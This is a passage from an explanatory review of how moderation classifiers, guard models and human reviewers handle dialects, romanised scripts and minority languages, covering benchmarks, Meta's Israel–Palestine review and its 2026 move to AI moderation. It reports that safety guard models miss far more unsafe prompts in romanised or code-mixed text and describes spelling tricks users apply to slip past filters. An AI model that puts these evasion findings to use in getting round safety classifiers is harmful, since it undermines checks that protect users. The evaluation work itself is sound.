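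Ten of the systems were classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled items. When trained on standard English alone, nine of them scored 1.4 to 3.6 F1 points lower on dialect versions of human-written items than on the originals. The tenth, which had been built on tweets about Covid-19, scored 11.4 points higher. On AI-written items, scores for the dialect versions were about the same or slightly higher. Lucas and colleagues suggest that classifiers recognise human-written disinformation by its style, which rewriting in dialect disturbs, while AI-written text has other traces that remain after rewriting.

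Some classifiers did much worse when human-written and AI-written items were mixed. The share of fake items missed rose by 27.1 percentage points for RoBERTa and 29.1 for XLM-RoBERTa, and F1 fell by more than 33% in the worst cases. Training on dialect versions fixed most of this for RoBERTa, raising its F1 from 87.3% to 97.1%.

That training also changed which errors were most common. Training on dialect items alone raised the classifiers' average false-positive rate by 4.7 points compared with the results on standard English. Training on standard and dialect items together raised it by 11.3 points, mostly because the rate for one older model, dEFEND, rose by 43.5 points. A developer who looked only at RoBERTa's improved F1 would miss that the same training can cause more false positives in another system.

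A platform could not correct many of these errors by moving the threshold, because the systems gave their wrong answers high probabilities. Lucas and colleagues examined 31,189 errors that appeared only after an item was rewritten in dialect. In 27,020 of them, a system labelled a real item fake, and in 81.4% of those cases it gave that label a probability above 0.95. Twitter posts made up a third of the test data but 71.7% of these false alarms.

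The other six systems were language models given instructions but no training for the task. The best, Mistral 7B, had an F1 of 78.3% on dialect items, 11 points lower than on standard English. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.2%, a drop of about 20 points, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.2%. Some models failed to give a usable answer for as many as 98% of items, so their scores partly reflect trouble following instructions. Lucas and colleagues advise against using language models for moderation without training them for the task, but none of the six had more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and much larger models may do better.

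In a further test, the prompt included a few labelled examples. Examples in standard English narrowed the gap between standard and dialect items from 63.0 to 18.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The same examples rewritten in the dialect narrowed it only to 57.3 points. The model apparently handled the dialect as poorly in the examples as in the test items.

Two conclusions in *DIA-HARM* don't fit its own figures. Its abstract attributes the best results to multilingual training and groups XLM-RoBERTa with the monolingual models that failed, but XLM-RoBERTa is also multilingual. When the researchers trained classifiers on one dialect and tested them on the others, XLM-RoBERTa averaged 39.8%, while mDeBERTa, another multilingual model, averaged 97.2%. They also report that Mistral 7B missed 99.3% of dialectal disinformation, which is hard to reconcile with the model's F1 of 78.3%.

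Most trained classifiers did only slightly worse on the rewritten dialects, which suggests that unfamiliar grammar alone does not cause many errors. Harris and colleagues found something similar in abuse detection, where swear words mattered more than constructions such as habitual "be". But the software in *DIA-HARM* mainly changes grammar, and sometimes garbles it, so a detector could do well on all 50 rewritten dialects and still miss a Singlish insult such as "CECA dogs", which is hard to recognise because of its vocabulary.

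### Five systems in English, Arabic and romanised Hindi

Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems on implicit hate and harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. The systems were the keyword list, the toxicity classifier, PolyGuard (7 billion parameters) and two sizes of Qwen3Guard (0.6 and 8 billion). The table gives the results for English and the two languages in which the guard models did worst. AUC is the chance that a system scores a random hateful case above a random harmless one. The keyword list gives no scores, so the last column shows its balanced accuracy instead. On both measures, 0.5 is the level of guessing.

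| Language | System | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| | Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| | PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| Arabic | Keyword list | 4.3% | 100.0% | 0.48 |
| | Toxicity classifier | 43.9% | 51.7% | 0.56 |
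| | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 43.4% | 49.7% | 0.55 |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 |
| | PolyGuard | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| Romanised Hindi | Keyword list | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.50 |
| | Toxicity classifier | 57.7% | 18.6% | 0.64 |
| | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 22.7% | 72.1% | 0.54 |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| | PolyGuard | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

In Arabic, PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard were equally poor at telling hateful cases from harmless ones, both with an AUC of 0.59. PolyGuard missed 15.9% of the hateful cases, compared with 63.4% for Qwen3Guard, because it flagged more content overall, including 69.0% of the harmless cases. Changing either system's threshold would reduce one type of error but increase the other, without making the system much more useful.

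Native speakers who labelled the same cases individually were far more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 0.99 in English, 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi. Across all eleven languages, the systems did reliably worse than the annotators in 51 of 55 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the annotators had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful.

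Romanised Hindi also shows that reporting only false positives can make moderation seem to treat speakers better than it does. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more hate in it than in any other. They flagged so little partly because they failed to recognise much of the text. The toxicity classifier caught 81.4% of the hate but also flagged more than half of the harmless cases.

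#### Why larger guard models widened the gap

In the nine languages other than Arabic and romanised Hindi, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The gap between the best and worst languages grew from about 0.2 to about 0.3. PolyGuard, which also averaged 0.81 in the nine languages, had a gap of 0.33.

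The experiment can't show why, but one likely reason is the training data. Sabadin and colleagues note that developers of multilingual guard models rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. Translation into Hindi normally produces Devanagari text, so the models may have had few examples of harm in romanised Hindi. A larger model can learn finer distinctions from its examples, but its size cannot make up for spellings that are rare in its training data.

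In an experiment with Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, training a classifier to recognise harm in one script did little to help it with the other, which supports this explanation. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, trained a small classifier on prompts in Bangla script. Its average F1 on the same kinds of prompts was 87.2% in Bangla script and 39.4% in Latin letters. When they trained it on prompts in Latin letters instead, it scored 80.2% on those and 44.7% in Bangla script.

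The Arabic results can't be due to script, because those test cases were not romanised. Official support for a language doesn't guarantee good results either, since PolyGuard's developers list both Arabic and Hindi among its 17 training languages.

Only one pair of models isolates the effect of size, because PolyGuard differs from Qwen3Guard in training as well as size. The test has only about 20 sentence patterns for implicit hate in each language, so small differences mean little, but the gaps in missed hate were larger than chance would produce. Native speakers wrote or checked the cases separately for each language, so some languages may have harder cases. Developers built the guard models to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech.

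All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that builds systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and would benefit if platforms accepted their argument that moderation should look for harmful behaviour instead of harmful words. But they tested no Tuteliq product, and they released the results for every case so others can check the figures. The experiment shows that existing systems do worse than native speakers, but it doesn't show that a behavioural system would do better.

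Other guard models err mainly by flagging too little. In the benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), which doesn't cover dialect, four guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than general language models. But of these, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. A platform therefore can't assume that a guard model will be stricter or more lenient than a general model without testing both on its own posts.

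### Bangla in two scripts

Kabir and colleagues also tested larger and newer models and compared scripts more directly. They prepared 2,049 test prompts in three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The table gives the share of the 1,351 unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe. TigerLLM is a model specialised in Bangla, and IndicGuard is a guard model for ten Indian languages.

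| System | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| TigerLLM | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
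| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

Romanising Bangla impaired the detection of unsafe prompts much more than mixing languages did. PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters as in Bangla script. TigerLLM also did worse on romanised text despite specialising in Bangla, while Gemma 4 was hardly affected. Mixing languages had little effect on average but could still change the verdict on a serious request. All six language models labelled a request for help in disposing of a corpse unsafe in Bangla script, but five of them labelled the mixed version safe.

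The differences between the columns are more reliable than the miss rates. Kabir and colleagues took the prompts from existing datasets and converted the old categories into new labels by fixed rules, without checking each prompt, so some "unsafe" prompts may be fairly mild. But every prompt has the same label in all three forms, so wrong labels can't easily explain why a system missed more unsafe prompts in Latin letters. A greater concern is that software produced the romanised and mixed versions and nobody checked them. Bangla speakers spell words in several ways when they use Latin letters, and they mix languages according to grammatical habits that word-by-word replacement does not follow.

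The study provides little evidence about over-flagging. The language models flagged only 0.8% of the safe prompts in Bangla script, but 576 of the 698 safe prompts were customer complaints about products, which hardly resemble abuse.

### Urdu posts and Arabic dialects

A study of Urdu seems at first to contradict the results for Bangla and Hindi. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, asked five models to label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English and labelled its own translations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their label for 16% to 18% of posts. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, changed theirs for 27% and 32%. Labels changed least often for posts in romanised Urdu, alone or mixed with English.

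However, like dialect consistency, this measure counts a hateful post as stable if the model misses it in both Urdu and English, because the label has not changed. The romanised and mixed posts also came from different datasets than the posts in Urdu script, and the mixed ones were originally labelled for emotion, not harm. So the study does not show that models are better at catching hate in romanised Urdu.

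Models sometimes miss hate in Urdu script that they can recognise in English. GPT-4o labelled 2.4% of posts normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in translation, and Qwen2.5 did so for 9.9%. These figures leave out hate that a model missed in both languages, which may be more common. All five models labelled the original post normal in 1,216 cases where annotators had labelled it hateful. Kara-Isitt and colleagues have not checked how many of those labels were wrong.

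The best evidence on Arabic dialects comes from text written by native speakers. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had speakers write 24,051 safe and unsafe chatbot prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. The researchers then trained MARBERTv2, a model built on a billion Arabic tweets, to tell the safe prompts from the unsafe ones. Its average F1 was 0.95 or more in every variety except Moroccan, where it was 0.85. The researchers suggest this is because Moroccan has more distinctive vocabulary and less training data. But the dataset had more examples in Moroccan than in Egyptian, Algerian or Palestinian, so a shortage of labelled prompts is not the whole explanation.

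Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored only 0.70 to 0.74 on the same task, even when given 14 examples. A much simpler classifier that counted words and letter sequences scored 0.93. Individual words must therefore be strong clues to which prompts in this dataset are unsafe, and real posts may be harder to classify.

Zaghouani and colleagues also gave 500 prompts to larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, and found that fewer than 5% of the replies were unsafe. This tests how a chatbot answers, not whether it can moderate posts. A model may reply harmlessly to a hateful prompt because it did not understand the prompt. The true share of unsafe replies may also be higher, since the model that judged them agreed with a human annotator on only 77.7% of a sample.

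None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and there seems to be no published test of them on dialect or romanised posts. The closest is Wang and Song's September 2026 test, in which four models all did well on HateCheck, but HateCheck's cases are in English. Newer models may have closed much of the gap in Bangla or Hindi, but good results in English would not show this, because the larger Qwen3Guard improved greatly in English and gained nothing in romanised Hindi.

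### Stereotypes about dialect speakers

Language models also associate dialects with character traits. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted an experiment in which people judge the same speaker in two guises. They gave language models text in AAE and in standard English and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives describing the writer. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), the models gave higher probabilities to negative stereotypes after text in AAE. Their associations were much more favourable when the prompt mentioned race openly, so a developer who only asked a model directly about Black people would have missed the prejudice.

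In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) looked for similar associations with seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German. They took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in these varieties and paired each with a standard German version corrected by a native speaker. They then had a model assign ten adjectives between two writers, one for each version. For the trait "uneducated", five of the adjectives suggested little education and five suggested a lot.

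The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite, minus 1. If a model gives the dialect writer four "uneducated" adjectives and one "educated" one, and the standard writer the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every choice followed the stereotype.

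All ten models tested, including GPT-5 Mini and Llama 3.1 70B, showed significant bias against dialect speakers. The bias also affected practical decisions, such as which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. Germans usually regard dialect speakers as friendly, but the models tended to associate them with unfriendliness. Bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it only showed the text. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found less prejudice when the prompt mentioned race than when it only showed text in AAE.

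The link with unfriendliness matters most for moderation, because a model that judges a writer hostile may judge their posts hostile too. But neither study asked models whether a post broke a rule. Bui and colleagues made each model choose between two writers, so even a slight preference could decide every answer. A moderation system usually scores one post at a time, so a slight preference would change the outcome only for posts close to the threshold. Törnberg's matched messages are better evidence of an effect on moderation, because the models had to judge whether each message was toxic.

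The German results are another reason for caution about telling a language model which dialect a post is in. In the Arabic study, which had models label prompts safe or unsafe, adding the name of the dialect made almost no difference for three of the four language models and lowered the F1 of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.74 to 0.70.

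## How platforms assign dialect posts to classifiers and reviewers

A large platform runs many classifiers and employs thousands of reviewers. Routing is the process of choosing the few that handle each post. Meta routes mainly by language, so a post in Palestinian Arabic may go to a classifier trained mostly on other dialects and then to a reviewer who grew up in Morocco.

Platforms publish little about how they route posts. Most of the evidence comes from a Meta-commissioned review of the company's conduct in Israel and Palestine, and from interviews by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation in Washington. These sources show how posts reach the wrong reviewer, but give no error rates for any dialect.

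### How a post reaches a reviewer

Software first guesses the language of a post, and if the platform has a classifier for that language, the classifier scores the post. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) describes a Facebook tool for terrorist content that removes some posts automatically and sends others to specialised reviewers, with the highest scores first. Reviewers also see posts that users report. TikTok moderators told Elswah that posts by users with hundreds of thousands of followers are an exception and are reviewed only by people.

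If a platform has no classifier for a language, a harmful post may stay up until somebody reports it. A platform that uses one classifier for a whole group of dialects will score the post, but the score may be based on the wrong meaning. The word *qar'a*, for example, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Only a reviewer who knows the dialect could correct such a misreading.

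### Reviewers who do not know the dialect

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results of an 18-month CDT study of moderation in four languages: Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua (a group of indigenous languages in the Andes). The researchers interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff, digital-rights advocates and academics, held roundtables with 39 experts in language technology, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. In the Maghreb they also ran five focus groups with about 25 users and content creators, but they switched to individual interviews for the other languages because these gave more detailed accounts.

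In all four cases, companies treated a language as a single skill that a reviewer either has or lacks:

| Language | How companies assigned posts |
|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Reviewers received posts from any Arab country, so a Tunisian might have to judge posts from the Gulf |
| Kiswahili | Mostly Kenyans reviewed posts, including those from Tanzania, and they also handled English posts from the US, the UK and Canada |
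| Tamil | Reviewers hired for their English received machine translations, without being told the original language |
| Quechua | A few speakers covered many varieties, and one company sometimes machine-translated posts into Spanish for review |

Some of the ways reviewers are chosen have little to do with language. Contractors in East Africa tend to hire people from the country where they have an office, mostly Kenya, to avoid visas and work permits. Reviewers of Arabic must pass a test on the region's dialects, but moderators said it was easy. One moderator told Elswah that most mistakes happened because reviewers did not understand the language. This is one person's impression, though moderators at both Meta and TikTok described being confused by dialects.

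Reviewers also have very little time. Moderators in the four-language study had to handle 700 to 1,000 cases a day or lose income, which works out to 29 to 41 seconds per case over eight hours. A TikTok moderator in the Maghreb had about 170 videos a day and between 20 seconds and a minute to decide on each, and sometimes played them at higher speed. Moderators there earned the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month, with a possible $100 bonus for meeting targets. They could lose pay or their job for mistakes, but looking up an unfamiliar word or asking a colleague would put them behind.

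The work also drives away experienced moderators. Several described anxiety, depression or insomnia from viewing violent material all day, and some were still taking medication after resigning. Their replacements need a long time to learn the policies. Elswah interviewed only six moderators, so the figures for pay and workload may not be typical, but speed targets and high turnover would make errors more likely in any language. The effect is worst for posts in an unfamiliar dialect, because they take longer to understand.

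### How reviewers' mistakes become training labels

Platforms use reviewers' decisions to train classifiers, so a mistake can affect later posts that the reviewer never sees. Suppose that 100 harmless posts contain the same local idiom and that reviewers wrongly remove 60 of them. A classifier trained on these decisions will give each post a score of about 0.6, meaning about a 60% chance that it breaks the rules. If the platform removes everything that scores above 0.5, it will remove all 100 posts, whereas it would remove none if the reviewers had wrongly removed only 40.

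Training can therefore correct mistakes that a minority of reviewers make, but it amplifies those that most of them make. Reviewers who don't know a dialect are likely to misread the same idioms. The classifier in the first example would be wrong about every post, yet it would appear 60% accurate when measured against the reviewers' decisions.

The contractors that label training data create similar problems because, according to Elswah, they often give text in any Arabic dialect to annotators from any Arab country. Researchers from the Maghreb said this had made the labels inconsistent and biased. Content creators in the region told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allahu akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which people commonly use in prayer or to express joy. A researcher at a social media company guessed that nobody who knew the phrase's everyday uses was present when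 engineers trained the model. Nobody has tested the creators' observation or the researcher's explanation.

### Palestinian Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into riots, rocket fire by Hamas and Israeli airstrikes. Palestinians complained that Meta was removing their posts about these events. The Oversight Board recommended an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility). BSR interviewed people inside and outside Meta, examined individual cases and analysed internal data, then published its findings in September 2022.

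BSR's conclusions rest on different kinds of evidence, and the ones about dialect are among the least certain:

| Conclusion | Basis | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user | Meta's internal data | The data indicated it |
| Software detected possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew | Meta's internal data | The data showed it |
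| Meta missed more harmful content in Hebrew | Internal documents and interviews | Indicated, but Meta had no measure of missed harm |
| Arabic posts went to reviewers who did not know the dialect | Internal documents | Possible |
| Arabic classifiers were less accurate for Palestinian Arabic | Internal documents and reasoning about the training labels | "May" in one passage, "likely" in another |

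BSR did not publish the rates behind the first two conclusions because it considered the data too unreliable to disclose in detail. For the first, BSR compared wrongful removals per user rather than per harmless post, so the result is not a false-positive rate. If Arabic speakers posted twice as much about the conflict as Hebrew speakers, they could have had twice as many wrongful removals per person even if Meta's systems were equally accurate in both languages. Arabic speakers had more wrongful removals per person, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to worse classifiers or reviewers.

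BSR gave plausible reasons for suspecting the classifiers. Palestinian Arabic is less common than some other dialects, and the reviewers who labelled the training data probably did not all understand it. BSR thought the classifiers had probably learned these reviewers' mistakes. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so Meta's Hebrew reviewers were fluent and very likely to understand the context.

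Meta had no working classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. BSR named these as the main reasons more harmful content stayed up in Hebrew. Without a classifier, Meta was less likely to delete harmless Hebrew posts automatically, but it had to rely more on people to find threats and hate speech. Meta also missed incitement in Arabic and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

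Dialect can explain only some of the errors in moderating Arabic. Meta bans praise of organisations that the US government designates as terrorist, including Hamas, which governed Gaza. Palestinians therefore broke this rule more often than others by discussing their own politics, and the penalties were severe. A contractor's employee also added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results. A speaker of any Arabic dialect would have recognised the mosque's name.

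Wrongful removals had lasting effects because each one could add a strike to the user's account. Strikes made an account harder to find or reduced the reach of its posts. Meta cancelled a strike if the user appealed successfully, but users who did not appeal kept their strikes.

#### What Meta changed

Three of BSR's 21 recommendations concerned routing and classifiers. BSR said Meta should continue developing ways to send Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect or region, assess whether a dialect-specific Arabic classifier was feasible and desirable, and continue work on Hebrew classifiers. In September 2022 Meta rejected one recommendation and promised to implement ten, implement four in part and study the feasibility of six, including dialect routing.

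Two years later, a joint letter from twelve civil society groups, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (30 October 2024), described both Meta's dialect routing and its Hebrew classifiers as incomplete. The groups complained that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine while hateful posts spread in Hebrew. They asked Meta to publish its Hebrew classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of harmful posts that a system finds, so it would also show what share the classifier misses.

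Meta launched its dialect-routing system the following month, three and a half years after the fighting. According to its final update on the review (Meta, 2025), the system detects the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to moderators who are likely to understand it, which goes further than Meta originally promised. The system had been running for a year by then, but Meta wrote only that it expected more accurate decisions and gave no figures from before or after the launch.

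The benefit of routing posts by dialect depends on how many reviewers know the dialect as well as on how reliably the software detects it. Suppose one in ten of Meta's Arabic reviewers understands Palestinian Arabic. If the company assigned Arabic posts at random, only 10% of Palestinian posts would reach one of them. If software correctly identified 80% of these posts and sent them to suitable reviewers, and assigned the rest at random, 82% would reach one. But if these reviewers could handle 1,000 posts a day and a crisis brought 8,000, seven out of eight posts would have to wait or go to someone else. Such a surge is realistic, because BSR found that the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days in May 2021. Meta says the new system can respond to changes in demand, but it does not say how many reviewers it has for each dialect.

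The final update lists 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented. These include four that Meta considered finished before BSR's review and had previously listed under "no further action". Meta's definition of "complete" also includes partial implementation of its commitments. The update individually covers only the five recommendations still open in mid-2024. Neither the Hebrew classifiers nor the dialect-specific Arabic classifier is among them, so the update does not settle the disagreement with ARTICLE 19 about Hebrew.

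Meta also decided to take no further action on a recommendation that it tell users exactly how a post broke a rule, saying it already gives specific reasons in the vast majority of cases. When it does not, dialect speakers have more difficulty appealing, because they cannot explain that Meta misunderstood a word if they do not know which word caused the removal.

### Global rules, local rules and JamiiForums

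Elswah and colleagues found that Meta, X and YouTube use largely the same rules everywhere. Company staff argued that this treats users equally and makes it harder for governments to demand special restrictions. Reviewers also have only one set of rules to learn. But rules written for English do not always fit other languages. Former Quechua moderators worked with policies translated from English into Spanish and then Quechua. They said some harmful posts stayed up because the insults had no Spanish equivalent, so no written rule clearly covered them.

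TikTok adapts some rules to each region. It used to divide the Arab world into three parts, each with its own slur list and cultural rules, but has since merged two of them. Moderators said a video of a woman in short sleeves was unacceptable from the Gulf but acceptable from Tunisia. In East Africa, Kenyans could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanians could not.

Reviewers who apply local rules may still not understand the local dialect. TikTok's reviewers reported the same confusion over dialects as Meta's, and many also forgot which rule applied in which country. Local rules can also suppress legitimate speech, because a platform that adopts a country's prevailing norms may remove posts by people trying to change them, such as campaigners for women's or LGBTQ rights.

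JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with three million users, relies mainly on people instead of software and assigns reviewers to posts from countries whose language and customs they know. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied, but they did not measure the platform's errors, and they question whether the approach would work on a much larger platform. Larger companies could still hire reviewers in both Kenya and Tanzania and assign posts by country without giving up automated detection or writing separate rules for every country.

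### What users reported and how they adapted

In CDT's survey, 41% of respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The share was highest among Tamil users (57.8%), followed by Quechua (42.2%), Maghrebi Arabic (41.4%) and Kiswahili (22.4%) users. These self-reported figures are not error rates, because some of the posts may have broken the rules. People who post more, or who write about politics, also have more chances to have a post removed or restricted. CDT's partner organisations distributed the survey, and respondents received $10, so the sample may not represent all users of these languages.

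Users whose posts were removed usually attributed this to something other than language. Tamil respondents most often thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions, while the Maghrebi and Quechua groups most often suspected political reasons. Kiswahili users tended to say they had broken the rules. A user cannot easily tell whether the platform removed a post because of its politics or because a reviewer misread it, since the platform may give the same explanation in both cases.

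Many users change how they write to keep their posts from being removed. Some Arabic speakers leave out the dots that distinguish many letters, replace letters with numbers, or use a watermelon emoji for Palestine. Tamil speakers put asterisks or spaces inside words, or reverse the order of characters. These changes can get posts past automated systems for a while, but platforms keep retraining their models. Abusive users can adopt the same tricks, and a retrained classifier might then treat the unusual spelling itself as a sign of abuse.

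Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua what they expected a platform to remove in Spanish, because they had noticed that Quechua posts often went unmoderated. The Quechua group still reported the second-highest rate of removals in the survey, but many of these users also post in Spanish, and the survey did not establish which language the removed posts were in. The lack of moderation also had a drawback, since users often reported more harassment when they wrote in Quechua than in Spanish.

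When platforms ignored reports of abuse, users in the Maghreb and East Africa organised large groups to report the same post or account. Mass reporting can force a platform to act, but people also use it to silence opponents. Other users asked civil society organisations with contacts at the companies to intervene. Advocates told Elswah that companies could still take months to respond, and many countries have no such organisations.

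### The move to AI review in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and code words. It promised to deploy them only after they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would still make the most important decisions, such as whether to restore a disabled account on appeal.

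By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of requests for some types of violation by the end of the year.

This could help dialect speakers. A language model can run continuously and handle a sudden rise in cases without the platform having to hire or relocate reviewers. It may also interpret Moroccan Arabic better than a reviewer from the Gulf. But a system can cover a language and still misread its dialects. The 98% includes Moroccans who write only in dialect, because they count as Arabic speakers, and it could include Quechua speakers who also know Spanish even if the system can't process Quechua.

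The new models may also repeat some of the old mistakes. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which also draws on the Financial Times, reports that Meta trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Reviewers may have corrected some errors on appeal, but only if they understood the dialect. It is unclear what now happens to the dialect routing that Meta launched in 2024, since finding a reviewer who knows Palestinian Arabic helps only if a person still reviews the post.

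In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that they should have left up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports these complaints and another, that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The employees were in a position to see such problems, but they gave no error rates, and they may have judged the AI systems harshly because colleagues had lost their jobs.

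Meta replied that, on average, its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations, the same figures it had given the Financial Times in June. Such an average can hide a drop in accuracy for small groups. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, including 5 on 50 dialect posts. An AI system that made 87 mistakes on the same decisions would have 13% fewer overall, even if 10 of its mistakes were on the dialect posts, doubling their error rate from 10% to 20%.

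Even a separate figure for each dialect would need careful interpretation, because it would depend on whom Meta compared the system with. A model could easily make fewer mistakes in Moroccan Arabic than reviewers who do not speak it, but more than Moroccans would. Results for one model also may not hold for another, and heise reports that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark.

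Neither the March announcement nor the November reply gives an error rate for any language or dialect, and Meta's final update on the BSR review gives none for Arabic. EU law requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, but not for Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil or Quechua. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls for independent oversight and regular audits of how language models perform. An audit could test the employees' complaint by having native speakers judge a random sample of decisions in each dialect, including decisions to leave posts up.

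## How unequal error between language communities is measured

To compare dialects fairly, an auditor has to choose the varieties, collect text in each, have native speakers label it, fix the threshold for flagging a post, calculate the false positive and false negative rates for each variety, and work out which differences are larger than chance would produce. A mistake at any step can make equal error rates look different or hide a real difference.

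Few published tests do all this. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. They judged that 18 of those 27 covered only standard varieties and that just five systematically measured errors on harmless text. The dialect count is rough, because when Wu rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two reviewers agreed little better than chance on dialect coverage and had to make their scoring rules more precise.

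### Choosing varieties and obtaining text

An average score across several language varieties may be far from the score for any of them. In RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark that Mustafa and Wu discuss, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil. The average of about 41% would mislead speakers of both. Auditors should report results for dialects, scripts and mixed text separately, and should choose these categories before seeing any results. Otherwise, an auditor could test twenty varieties and publish only the best and worst results, which would almost always show a gap.

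Posts collected from users are the most realistic test material because they contain the slurs, jokes, spellings and subjects that a platform's system has to handle. Only a random sample of these posts can show how often the system errs in practice, but such a sample contains very few harmful posts. Searching for offensive words instead mostly finds the kinds of abuse researchers already know about. Speakers of two dialects may also write about different things, which has complicated comparisons of African American English (AAE) with other English since 2019.

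Native speakers can also write harmful and harmless cases that look alike. HateCheck contains both "That's a great fucking idea" and a sentence that uses the same swear word to attack women. A system that treats the two alike is probably responding to the swear word. Sabadin and colleagues want to extend this method to harm without offensive words. In their example, a 13-year-old receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" from either an unknown adult or an older sibling planning a surprise. The wording is identical, so each test case has to include who sent it. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with pairs like this for grooming, coercion or scams in any language.

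Matched cases provide many harmful examples and control for wording and subject. They cannot show how often a system errs on ordinary posts, because most posts resemble abuse less closely than these cases do. The native speakers who write test cases may also represent only part of a language. For AraSafe, another benchmark in the review, 110 native speakers from eight countries contributed Arabic prompts, but about two thirds of them came from Egypt.

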